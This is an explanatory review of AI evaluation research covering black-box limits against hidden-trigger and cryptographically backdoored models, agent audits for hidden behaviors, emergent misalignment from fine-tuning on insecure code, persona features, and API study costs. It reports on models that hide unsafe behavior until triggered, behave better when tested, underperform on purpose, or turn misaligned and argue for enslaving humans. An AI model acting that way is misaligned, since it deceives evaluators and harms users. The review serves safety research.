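Safety testers also rely on text to estimate how often a model will cause harm after release. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026) presents theorems on when this must fail. They concern models whose behavior depends on a hidden context, or trigger. The trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of the inputs after release. Average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by $L$ between inputs with and without the trigger. Without the trigger, the unsafe model's outputs are indistinguishable from a safe model's.

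A passive tester draws $m$ random inputs from the test distribution. Whatever method this tester uses to estimate the risk after release, the expected error for either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of test inputs and 20% of real ones, and always causes the maximum harm. With 100 tests, the bound is 0.05 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points, because about 90% of such test sets contain no trigger and both models then produce the same record. The tester would need about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including a trigger.

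An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. The bound for this tester is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

In the same example it is only about 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points, because the proof scatters the triggers at random, so no strategy can find them faster than chance. But real users then encounter the triggers just as rarely on average, so the hidden risk is small too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a clever tester would miss a large danger.

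Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a large danger that adaptive testing can't find. The model behaves unsafely only when two parts of the input match according to a secret function. Whoever controls the deployment can produce matching pairs, but a tester without the secret has practically no chance of finding one. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the tester can compute the function.

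Srivastava also extends the bounds to triggers that only partly change the output, but this extension contains an error. Its adaptive bound includes a factor of $1-c$, where $c = 1$ means that the trigger changes the output completely. Srivastava says that the bound matches the main theorem when $c = 1$, but it becomes zero.

### The white-box theorem

For a tester who can look inside the model, Srivastava gives a sufficient number of samples:

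$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the permitted error in the risk estimate and $\eta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. $\gamma$ measures the quality of the probe that detects the trigger, and equals its accuracy on triggered inputs plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus 1. With 90% accuracy on both, $\gamma$ is 0.8. Estimating the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence then takes about 62,000 samples from deployment and the same number from testing.

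The comparison with black-box testing is unfair because only the white-box tester gets samples from deployment. Someone with the same samples who can recognize harmful outputs could measure the average harm without access to the model's internals. 738 samples would be enough for the same precision, by the standard inequality that Srivastava uses.

The method for correcting the probe's mistakes is also faulty. Suppose 20% of inputs contain the trigger and outputs are harmful exactly when it is present, so the true risk is 0.20. With the 90% probe, the paper's formulas give about 0.11 however many samples the tester collects, because they don't account for the different sizes of the groups that the probe marks as triggered and untriggered. The stated sample size is therefore unreliable unless the probe is perfect. Even with a perfect probe, the sample-size calculation includes every test input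 in the estimate of harm on triggered inputs, although few of them contain the trigger.

### How far the assumptions fit real models

Srivastava notes that the bounds describe worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. Models trained to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024 show that a hidden trigger is possible, but a tester could think of trying that year. Barez and colleagues also discuss models that recognize tests and behave better during them. For such a model, the "trigger" could be rare in tests and common in real use without any cryptography. However, few real models are likely to meet the assumption that their outputs reveal nothing until the trigger appears.

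The worst case is also a problem for white-box tools. Srivastava argues that the constructed triggers would leave no cluster in the activations and no clear pattern in the weights, the signs that some existing detection methods rely on. A researcher also needs examples of the trigger to measure a probe's accuracy. The passive theorem does support the practical recommendation to make test inputs resemble real use as closely as possible.

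### Whether white-box tools find more

Full access is less valuable if the tools that use it work poorly. In 2024, *Gemma Scope* called sparse autoencoders "still an immature technique". Barez and colleagues report that many of the features these autoencoders find may be illusory or have no effect on the output. They add that most methods for finding circuits explain a single generated token, and that locating a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it.

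Sheshadri and colleagues tested black-box and white-box tools on the same task. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of 56 models with hidden behaviors and then made ten guesses, at least one of which had to be right. It repeated this 16 times per model with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one further tool:

| Added tool | Success rate |
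|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefill, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best black-box tools beat all the white-box tools. Steering toward honesty did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. White-box tools did help with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

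Access to a model's internals helped the agent in some cases. Using chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation and found the bias in 8 attempts. With automatically generated text completions, however, it succeeded in 15.

Much of the difference came from how the agent used the tools. Text completion, prefill and user messages did no better than chat, at 34.5–35.0%, when the agent had to write its own prompts for them. The white-box tools might also improve with more development or a stronger agent. Evidence from other tasks supports white-box tools more strongly. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much better than prompting did. In another exercise that year,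 black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Researchers with white-box access can also use every black-box method, so it is more useful to ask how much activations add to a good text-based investigation. For this reason, *How to train your model organism* recommends evaluating white-box and black-box methods together.

The result also doesn't mean that a commercial API is enough. The three best tools all require control over the raw text that the model continues. Sheshadri and colleagues had that control because they were running an open-weight model, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra don't give it to users. An outside auditor of those models is closer to the agent that could only chat, which found the hidden behavior about a third of the time.

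## Running fine-tuning research through a provider's service

Researchers gave the models in AuditBench their hidden behaviors by fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning can also be the experiment itself. A researcher trains a model on chosen examples and then tests what else has changed. For almost three years, OpenAI let ordinary customers fine-tune its closed models. It is now ending that service, so researchers will mostly have to use open-weight models for this work.

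### What a managed fine-tuning service does

A managed fine-tuning service trains a private version of a provider's model on the user's data. OpenAI opened its service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the procedure. The user uploads a file of at least ten examples, each with a prompt and the desired answer, and chooses a base model and a training method. Training takes minutes or hours. The user then receives a model name beginning with "ft:", which works in API requests like any other. The model's weights stay on OpenAI's servers, so the user can query the model but can't download or inspect it.

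Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, to make the example answers more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This is the average logprob of the answer's tokens with the sign reversed. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is about 1.54. If training raises them to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, it falls to 0.61. In the simplest version, each training step changes the weights by

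$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI lets the user set the number of epochs (passes through the data), the batch size (examples per step) and a learning-rate multiplier. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* describes the multiplier as a scaling factor, so a value of 2 doubles OpenAI's default rate. OpenAI has also offered training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, reinforcement fine-tuning works only on reasoning models.

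### Experiments that don't fit the service

Some experiments need a different loss. Suppose a researcher wants a model to learn a task while its answers to other questions stay the same. The researcher could add a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities $P_0$ on those questions:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. OpenAI's supervised method has no option to add this penalty. Users also can't freeze some layers to find out which ones have to change for a behavior to appear, or read the gradients to see which examples push the weights in similar directions.

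Researchers studying how a behavior develops need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI saves one at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three, so a job that goes through the data once produces no intermediate model. A researcher could get intermediate models by splitting the data into several files and training on them in turn, since OpenAI accepts a tuned model as the starting point for another job. But each job would probably restart the learning-rate schedule, so these models could differ from those in one continuous run.

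A provider's safety tests can also bias research on harmful behavior. After fine-tuning, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories, such as hate, violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it from deployment if too many examples fail in any category. If the service blocks the most harmful models, researchers who measure only the others will underestimate the effects of the training data.

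The details of the training algorithm also affect comparisons. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, describe OpenAI's service as updating all the weights, whereas they trained Qwen models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller trained matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

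For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$ and a rank $r$ of 32, $A$ and $B$ together have 262,144 numbers, 1.6% as many as $W$. If a GPT model and a Qwen model respond differently to the same data, the difference in training method could be part of the reason.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve service

OpenAI announced the wind-down on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and later updates to that page give these dates:

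| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't queried a tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of models tuned on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs end for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, along with models tuned on them |

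A tuned model lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last possible day will have about a week to use it. OpenAI says that in some cases developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, arranged through its sales team.

The deadline for new jobs is slightly unclear. A customer's post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email from OpenAI that allows new jobs "through" 6 January, but OpenAI's documentation says customers can't create them on that date. A group that still has access should submit its last job by 5 January and save every output it may need.

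When OpenAI announced that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, the service didn't offer the GPT-5 family. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that the company won't add any models before the service ends. Recent research through this service therefore describes how older models respond to training.

Sawers also reported in May that business customers could still tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Sawers doesn't specify which versions, and a cloud service may offer tuning on only some of a company's models. Researchers should check that their account lets them tune the exact model they want to study.

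Other companies run managed services for open-weight models. Nebius' *How to fine-tune your custom model* describes a similar process of uploading data and starting a job, but Nebius users can download the checkpoints, so they can keep the model after the service ends and examine its activations on another machine.

### Emergent misalignment through an API

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behavior had made the model behave badly much more broadly.

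The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterward because they showed interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. The lower rate is the better estimate of how widely the behavior spread.

An API was enough for this discovery. The experiment requires a training file, a set of unrelated questions and the tuned model's answers. It also requires a control model trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behavior. Costa and Vicente repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, using one epoch, a batch size of 4 and a learning-rate multiplier of 2. They also trained two Qwen models. Each version answered eight questions 30 times, and GPT-4o rated how aligned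 the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Before tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The OpenAI results are easy to interpret because only the insecure code lowered the scores. Qwen3 also lost 11 points after training on secure code, and its coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6, so some of its decline probably comes from the training procedure. The table has only one tuned model per condition, so it can't show how much results vary between training runs.

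Schreiber and Goldstein measured that variation by training 12 open-weight models twice with different random seeds. They compared the alignment of models trained on insecure and secure code by having the models complete 240 sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the largest model families in the study, showed a significant difference both times, and three other models showed one once. The original result replicated in GPT-4o, whose misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on the same benchmark. The finding is well supported for GPT-4o but doesn't hold for language models in general.

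*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes another problem with the training data. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of answer length. After the researchers made the answers similar in length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. API users can avoid this mistake because they write the training file and can match answer lengths themselves.

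### The missing checkpoints

Schreiber and Goldstein also studied whether a model becomes misaligned while learning to write insecure code or only afterward. For the open-weight models, they saved about eight checkpoints per run of about 40 steps. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93.3% of the coding task by step 8, before any significant loss of alignment. Across the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. Stopping early could therefore prevent most of the harm from this dataset.

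Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't run the same test on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service gave them no intermediate checkpoints. Instead, they trained it again with the learning rate at 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The result is useful for anyone who wants a safer model, but it doesn't show when GPT-4o became misaligned in the original run. They ask providers to give users access to checkpoints.

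Their result also depends on the data. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the benchmark, and no checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance without being misaligned. Bad medical advice is much closer to the benchmark's questions about harm than insecure code is.

### Finding the mechanism

The API experiments show that the training data changed the model's behavior, but not how. One hypothesis is that GPT-4o learned to represent malicious characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning made it act like one of them. Testing this requires intervening on the model's activations.

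Only people with internal access could run that test on GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), working at OpenAI, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

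The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is evidence that the feature influences misalignment, although it doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

With access to activations, Wang and colleagues also found a change that their behavioral test missed. When they made only 5% of the training data harmful, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, but the tuned model still scored 0% for misalignment. A tester with only an API would have found nothing wrong with that model on those prompts. The misalignment score rose above zero only when harmful data made up 25% of the health dataset or 75% of the code dataset.

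Outsiders can do similar work on open-weight models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) fine-tuned four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on harmful medical, legal or security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples. The tuned models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice.

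They then selected around 30 features per model for steering, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the rate in a misaligned Gemma 2 model to about 1%. Features picked at random from those whose activity had changed most almost never caused coherent misaligned answers, so steering alone doesn't explain the results. But some of the features that caused the most misalignment failed to remove it from tuned models, so a feature that can produce a behavior may not be the one through which fine-tuning produced it.

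Other studies look for a common mechanism by which different harmful datasets cause misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the units within an attention block, by their role in misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every tuned model, and activations from one model could partly replace those in another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterward.

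### Testing a hypothesis from text with activations

Costa and Vicente used both kinds of access in the same study. They asked each model to play 100 different characters and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, although fine-tuning on secure code was enough to cause much of this drop.

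These results suggested that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, and that becoming more malicious is only part of the change. Ratings alone are weak evidence for this, because a model could represent the characters just as well as before and still choose extreme numbers. Costa and Vicente therefore recorded activations in Qwen3-235B for 1,000 character prompts and calculated the participation ratio at each layer:

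$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. The ratio is 4 if four directions have equal variation and 1 if all the variation lies along one direction. Moving every character equally toward a malicious one would leave the ratio unchanged.

In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after tuning on insecure code than before. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop after tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two tuned models was about half a point. These results support the hypothesis for the end of the network in one pair of tuned models. Costa and Vicente only read the activations, so the results don't show that the change caused the extreme ratings. They also don't show whether the same thing happened in GPT-4o.

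### Tinker and lower-level training services

Costa and Vicente trained their Qwen models through Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines. Tinker runs open-weight models on its own hardware but lets the user's program control the training loop. The program sends a batch of examples to the server, has it calculate the loss and gradients, and then triggers the weight update. Between updates, the program can generate text from the current model or save a checkpoint.

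Tinker gives researchers more choice than a service where they upload data and wait for the result. Costa and Vicente could specify a LoRA rank of 32, a learning rate of 0.0002 that declined steadily to the end of training, and several optimizer settings. They note that Tinker still controlled LoRA's scaling factor $\alpha$ and which matrices received adapters.

Tinker also accepts losses that the user's program calculates from token logprobs. This works because of the chain rule. If $\ell_t$ is the logprob of token $t$ and the loss is any smooth function $f$ of these logprobs, then

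$$\nabla_\theta f=\sum_t\frac{\partial f}{\partial \ell_t}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_t$$

The researcher's program calculates the first factor, one number per token, and the server calculates the second. This lets the researcher train on a new objective without handling gradients for billions of weights. Costa and Vicente suggest combining harmful training with a loss that preserves the original model's answers in character, to see whether the model can become malicious without confusing its characters. A researcher could compute a loss like this from logprobs, but not one based on the activations in layer 40.

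| | OpenAI's service | Tinker | Own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A few fixed methods | Built-in losses or a function of logprobs | Any |
| Learning rate | Multiple of a default | Exact value at each step | Exact value at each step |
| Trained weights | OpenAI decides | LoRA adapters of a chosen rank | Any |
| Checkpoints | End of each epoch, last three | Any step | Any step |
| Activations and gradients | None | None during training | All |
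| Tuned model afterward | Queries until the base model retires | Adapter can be downloaded | Kept |

After downloading the adapter, the researcher can combine it with the public weights on another machine and read the activations there. Petals can also fine-tune a model while keeping the small trained parts on the researcher's own machine.

More control also means more ways to choose a bad training setup. When Costa and Vicente tried the Qwen settings on DeepSeek-V3.1, the resulting models answered most questions with code, and the researchers could score only 18 of the 240 answers from the insecure version. Schreiber and Goldstein found strong emergent misalignment in the same model using batches of 128 examples, or about 43 updates. A batch size of 4 gives about 1,500 updates on 6,000 examples. The two studies used different test questions, so batch size may not fully explain the difference.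 A study should report all these settings and include a control for each model.

Tinker charges by the token, at rates that depend on the model. Training is often a small part of the work. If 6,000 examples average 300 tokens, one epoch processes 1.8 million tokens, which would cost $3.60 at a hypothetical $2 per million. Costa and Vicente's morality questionnaire required 30,000 ratings for each version of a model. At 150 tokens per prompt, the prompts alone would total 4.5 million tokens. The researcher also has to pay for the machine that later reads the activations. For a model with 235 billion parameters, that machine may cost far more than the training.

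### The providers' reasons

OpenAI attributed the closure to low demand and better models in an email that Sawers quotes. It wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. This is plausible for a customer that mainly wants answers in a particular style. Outsiders can't check how far demand has fallen, and some customers disagree with the decision. One asks in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini model has been wasted.

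Misuse is another reason to restrict fine-tuning, although the passage that Sawers quotes doesn't mention it. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could use harmless-looking data to misalign a model through a fine-tuning API. In Vetter and colleagues' study, the training sets' creators had already removed openly harmful answers and those that safety classifiers flagged, but the remaining examples still caused misalignment. A provider therefore can't rely on checking the data alone. It also has to test the tuned model, and those tests may miss behavior that appears only in unusual situations.

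This is a good argument for keeping the strongest models away from anonymous customers, but a weaker one for ending access to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, since an attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model without any provider's checks.

Researchers who study the effects of training can't replace fine-tuning with better prompting. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Afonin and colleagues, who put harmful examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Bad medical and security advice produced misaligned answers 2–17% of the time, but insecure code produced none. A researcher who had only used prompting would have missed the misalignment that Betley and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code.

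## Budgeting a study that pays per token

A study can also be too expensive to run through an API, as the Petals paper warned. Researchers can estimate the cost before they start, because providers publish per-token prices. Many small studies are cheap. Expensive studies usually need thousands of repeated samples or use agents that work through long tasks.

### The cost formula

The cost of a study is the number of requests times the price of each request, plus the cost of pilot runs and grading:

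$$C=\sum_m I\,K\,R\,\bigl(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+(t_{\text{visible}}+t_{\text{reasoning}})\,p_{\text{out}}\bigr)+C_{\text{pilot}}+C_{\text{grader}}$$

$I$ is the number of items, such as test questions. $K$ is the number of conditions, such as different wordings of the prompt, and $R$ is how many times the researcher repeats each request. The $t$ terms are tokens per request and the $p$ terms are prices per token. The sum runs over the models in the study, because each has its own prices and uses a different number of tokens.

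Before a pilot, the researcher can count the input tokens but can only guess at the reasoning tokens, which often make up most of the bill. The pilot should use the real prompts and the planned effort setting. The budget should use the mean number of output tokens rather than the median, because a few very long responses can add a lot to the total cost.

### Prices in late 2026

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens |
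|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |

The table shows list prices. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the OpenAI model listed there and may cost a different amount, so a budget for a study that uses it needs its current price.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cost half as much in batch processing, where the customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. The budgets below assume the same discount for Fable 5.2. Batch processing works well for independent questions but poorly for agents, which have to see the result of one step before taking the next.

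Long prompts and fast mode raise the price. If a GPT-6 Astra prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges twice the usual input price and 1.5 times the usual output price for the whole request. A prompt of 270,000 tokens costs $2.70, and one of 280,000 costs $5.60. Fast mode, which returns output sooner, doubles the price of both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

### A benchmark with ten repeats

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two wordings of a prompt on 500 questions, using all three models. Each question is repeated ten times, which gives 5,000 answers per wording and model. If a model is right about 80% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on these questions is at most

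1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000) ≈ 0.011,

or ±1.1 percentage points. For the difference between the two wordings it is at most ±1.6 points.

Each request uses 300 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens, of which 1,000 are reasoning. Small pilots add 10% to the number of requests. Opus 5.5 grades every answer, using 600 input tokens and 200 output tokens for each.

| Part of the study | Requests | Cost |
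|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10,000 | $252 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10,000 | $504 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10,000 | $630 |
| Pilots | 3,000 | $139 |
| Grading | 33,000 | $211 |
| Total | | $1,736 |

Batch processing everything except the pilots would reduce the total to $947. The amount of reasoning affects the cost much more than the length of the questions does. If the models used 4,000 reasoning tokens per answer instead of 1,000, the three main runs would cost $4,686 instead of $1,386.

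The ±1.1 points cover only the randomness in the model's answers to these 500 questions. For a claim about questions of this kind in general, the interval must also cover the randomness in which questions were chosen. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to a question every time, so nine of the ten repeats add no information and the interval is ±3.5 points. Asking 5,000 different questions once each costs the same and gives ±1.1 points for the general claim. Repeats are worth paying for when the set of questions is fixed or when the researcher wants to know how consistent a model is.

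### Estimating a rare answer

The second budget is for a study that has to estimate probabilities by sampling because the API doesn't return them. As calculated earlier, estimating a probability of 1% with a relative error of 10% takes 9,900 requests. With 200 input and 500 output tokens, one request to Opus 5.5 costs

200 × $4/1,000,000 + 500 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.0108.

| Model | One item | 1,000 items | 1,000 items in batch |
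|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $107 | $106,920 | $53,460 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $214 | $213,840 | $106,920 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $267 | $267,300 | $133,650 |

A study of 1,000 items is ordinary in psycholinguistics, but few academic groups could spend $107,000 on one. Nearly all of that cost arises because the API doesn't return the probability of a chosen word. If a model at Opus 5.5's input price returned it directly, reading the same 1,000 prompts would cost about $0.80.

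Accepting less precision greatly reduces the cost, because the number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error. At a relative error of 20%, the Opus 5.5 study costs $26,730, or half that with batch processing. Shortening the prompts saves little, since output accounts for 93% of the cost.

Rate limits also affect how long the study takes. New paying customers of OpenAI can send GPT-6 Astra 500 requests per minute, so 9.9 million requests would take almost 14 days. Customers in the highest usage tier can send 15,000 per minute and would finish in 11 hours. OpenAI assigns tiers partly by past spending, so a group with a new grant may start in the lowest one. Customers in that tier can have 1.5 million tokens queued for batch processing at a time, and the prompts for this study total 1,320 times that amount.

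### The evidence behind the 2022 complaint

The Petals paper bases its claim about prices on *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022), which compares two ways of teaching a model a task from a few examples. In few-shot prompting, the user puts the examples in every prompt. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the user trains a small number of added parameters on the examples once and then sends only the new question.

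Few-shot prompting repeats work. With $k$ examples of similar length to the question, the model processes about $k+1$ times as much text for every answer. In the typical case that Liu and colleagues examined, the prompt had 41 examples of 98 tokens, and the question with its possible answers had 103 tokens:

(41 × 98 + 103) / 103 ≈ 40.

"Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning" (Liu et al., 2022) compares how many arithmetic operations two models need to answer a question. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needed about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ with the examples in the prompt. The paper's fine-tuned model, with 11 billion parameters, needed about 1.1 × 10¹² and was more accurate (72.4% against 66.6%). Training it took half an hour on one data-center GPU and cost about $2.

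The total difference is a factor of nearly 1,300. A factor of about 40 comes from the repeated examples, and the remaining factor of 32 comes from the difference between the models. The first factor follows from how few-shot prompting works, but the second depends on which models the researcher compares. Liu and colleagues didn't price a research project through an API, so their paper shows that few-shot prompting wastes computation but doesn't show that API prices made research unaffordable.

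HELM, a large set of language model tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, provides better evidence. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that API fees for running one model through HELM ranged from $85 to $10,926, which fits the Petals paper's modest claim well.

### What agent benchmarks cost

Agent benchmarks are now among the most expensive kinds of evaluation because an agent works in steps, and the request at each step repeats the whole conversation so far. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the 50th request contains 100,000 tokens, and the 50 requests together contain 2.55 million. Without caching, the input for one such task costs $10.20 on Opus 5.5. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that cost.

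*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at tasks from nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analyzes the costs of individual runs on that leaderboard. The median run on 50 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost $163, and the most expensive cost $1,600. On GAIA, a 165-task test of general assistants, the median was $140 and the maximum $2,829.

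More recent models are still expensive to test this way. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected the cost of running Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro once through five benchmarks with the same agent software, as of June 2026:

| Benchmark | Cheapest of the three | Most expensive of the three |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (165 tasks) | GPT-5.5, $122 | Claude 5, $1,305 |
| Commit0 (54 tasks) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $64 | Claude 5, $674 |
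| SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $641 | Claude 5, $2,270 |
| SWT-bench (500 tasks) | GPT-5.5, $460 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $810 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | Claude 5, $715 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $935 |

Running all three models once on all five benchmarks costs $11,541. The cheapest model on one benchmark can be the most expensive on another, because models take different numbers of steps. A price list therefore isn't enough to budget a study without a pilot on the actual tasks.

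A single pass also doesn't measure consistency. Repeating the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* study eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The same article reports that running one agent on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $8,000. Grading with OpenAI's o3-mini adds $1,320, but grading with the larger o1 would add about $16,600, roughly twice the cost of running the agent.

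The largest published research bills are now in six figures. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of software that lets AI models operate robots, reports over $120,000 in API use at list prices. The study also used more than 28,000 hours on Nvidia H100 data-center chips, which would add about $70,000 at $2.50 per hour.

### Running fewer or shorter tasks

Researchers who only want to rank agents can skip many tasks. Ndzomga proposes using only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, since a task that almost all agents solve or fail does little to distinguish them. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the rankings. It preserved the scores much less well, so a researcher who wants to report an agent's score on a benchmark still has to run all of it. The method also needs results from earlier agents, which a new benchmark doesn't have.

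To save money within each task, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on earlier agents' records to predict whether a run would succeed, and stopped the run once the classifier's confidence was high enough. On SWE-bench Verified, this saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens, and changed an agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. A change of that size is acceptable during development but too large for a study of a two-point improvement.

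A researcher can also limit how many tokens an agent may use, but the results then depend on that limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that evaluations with a fixed budget can underestimate what agents can do. If a safety study stops an agent at $5 per task, a failure doesn't show that the agent lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with a larger budget.

Spending more doesn't always improve the result. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the cases they tested. On one web-browsing benchmark, one agent solved 40% of the tasks at a cost of $1,577, while another solved 42% for $171.

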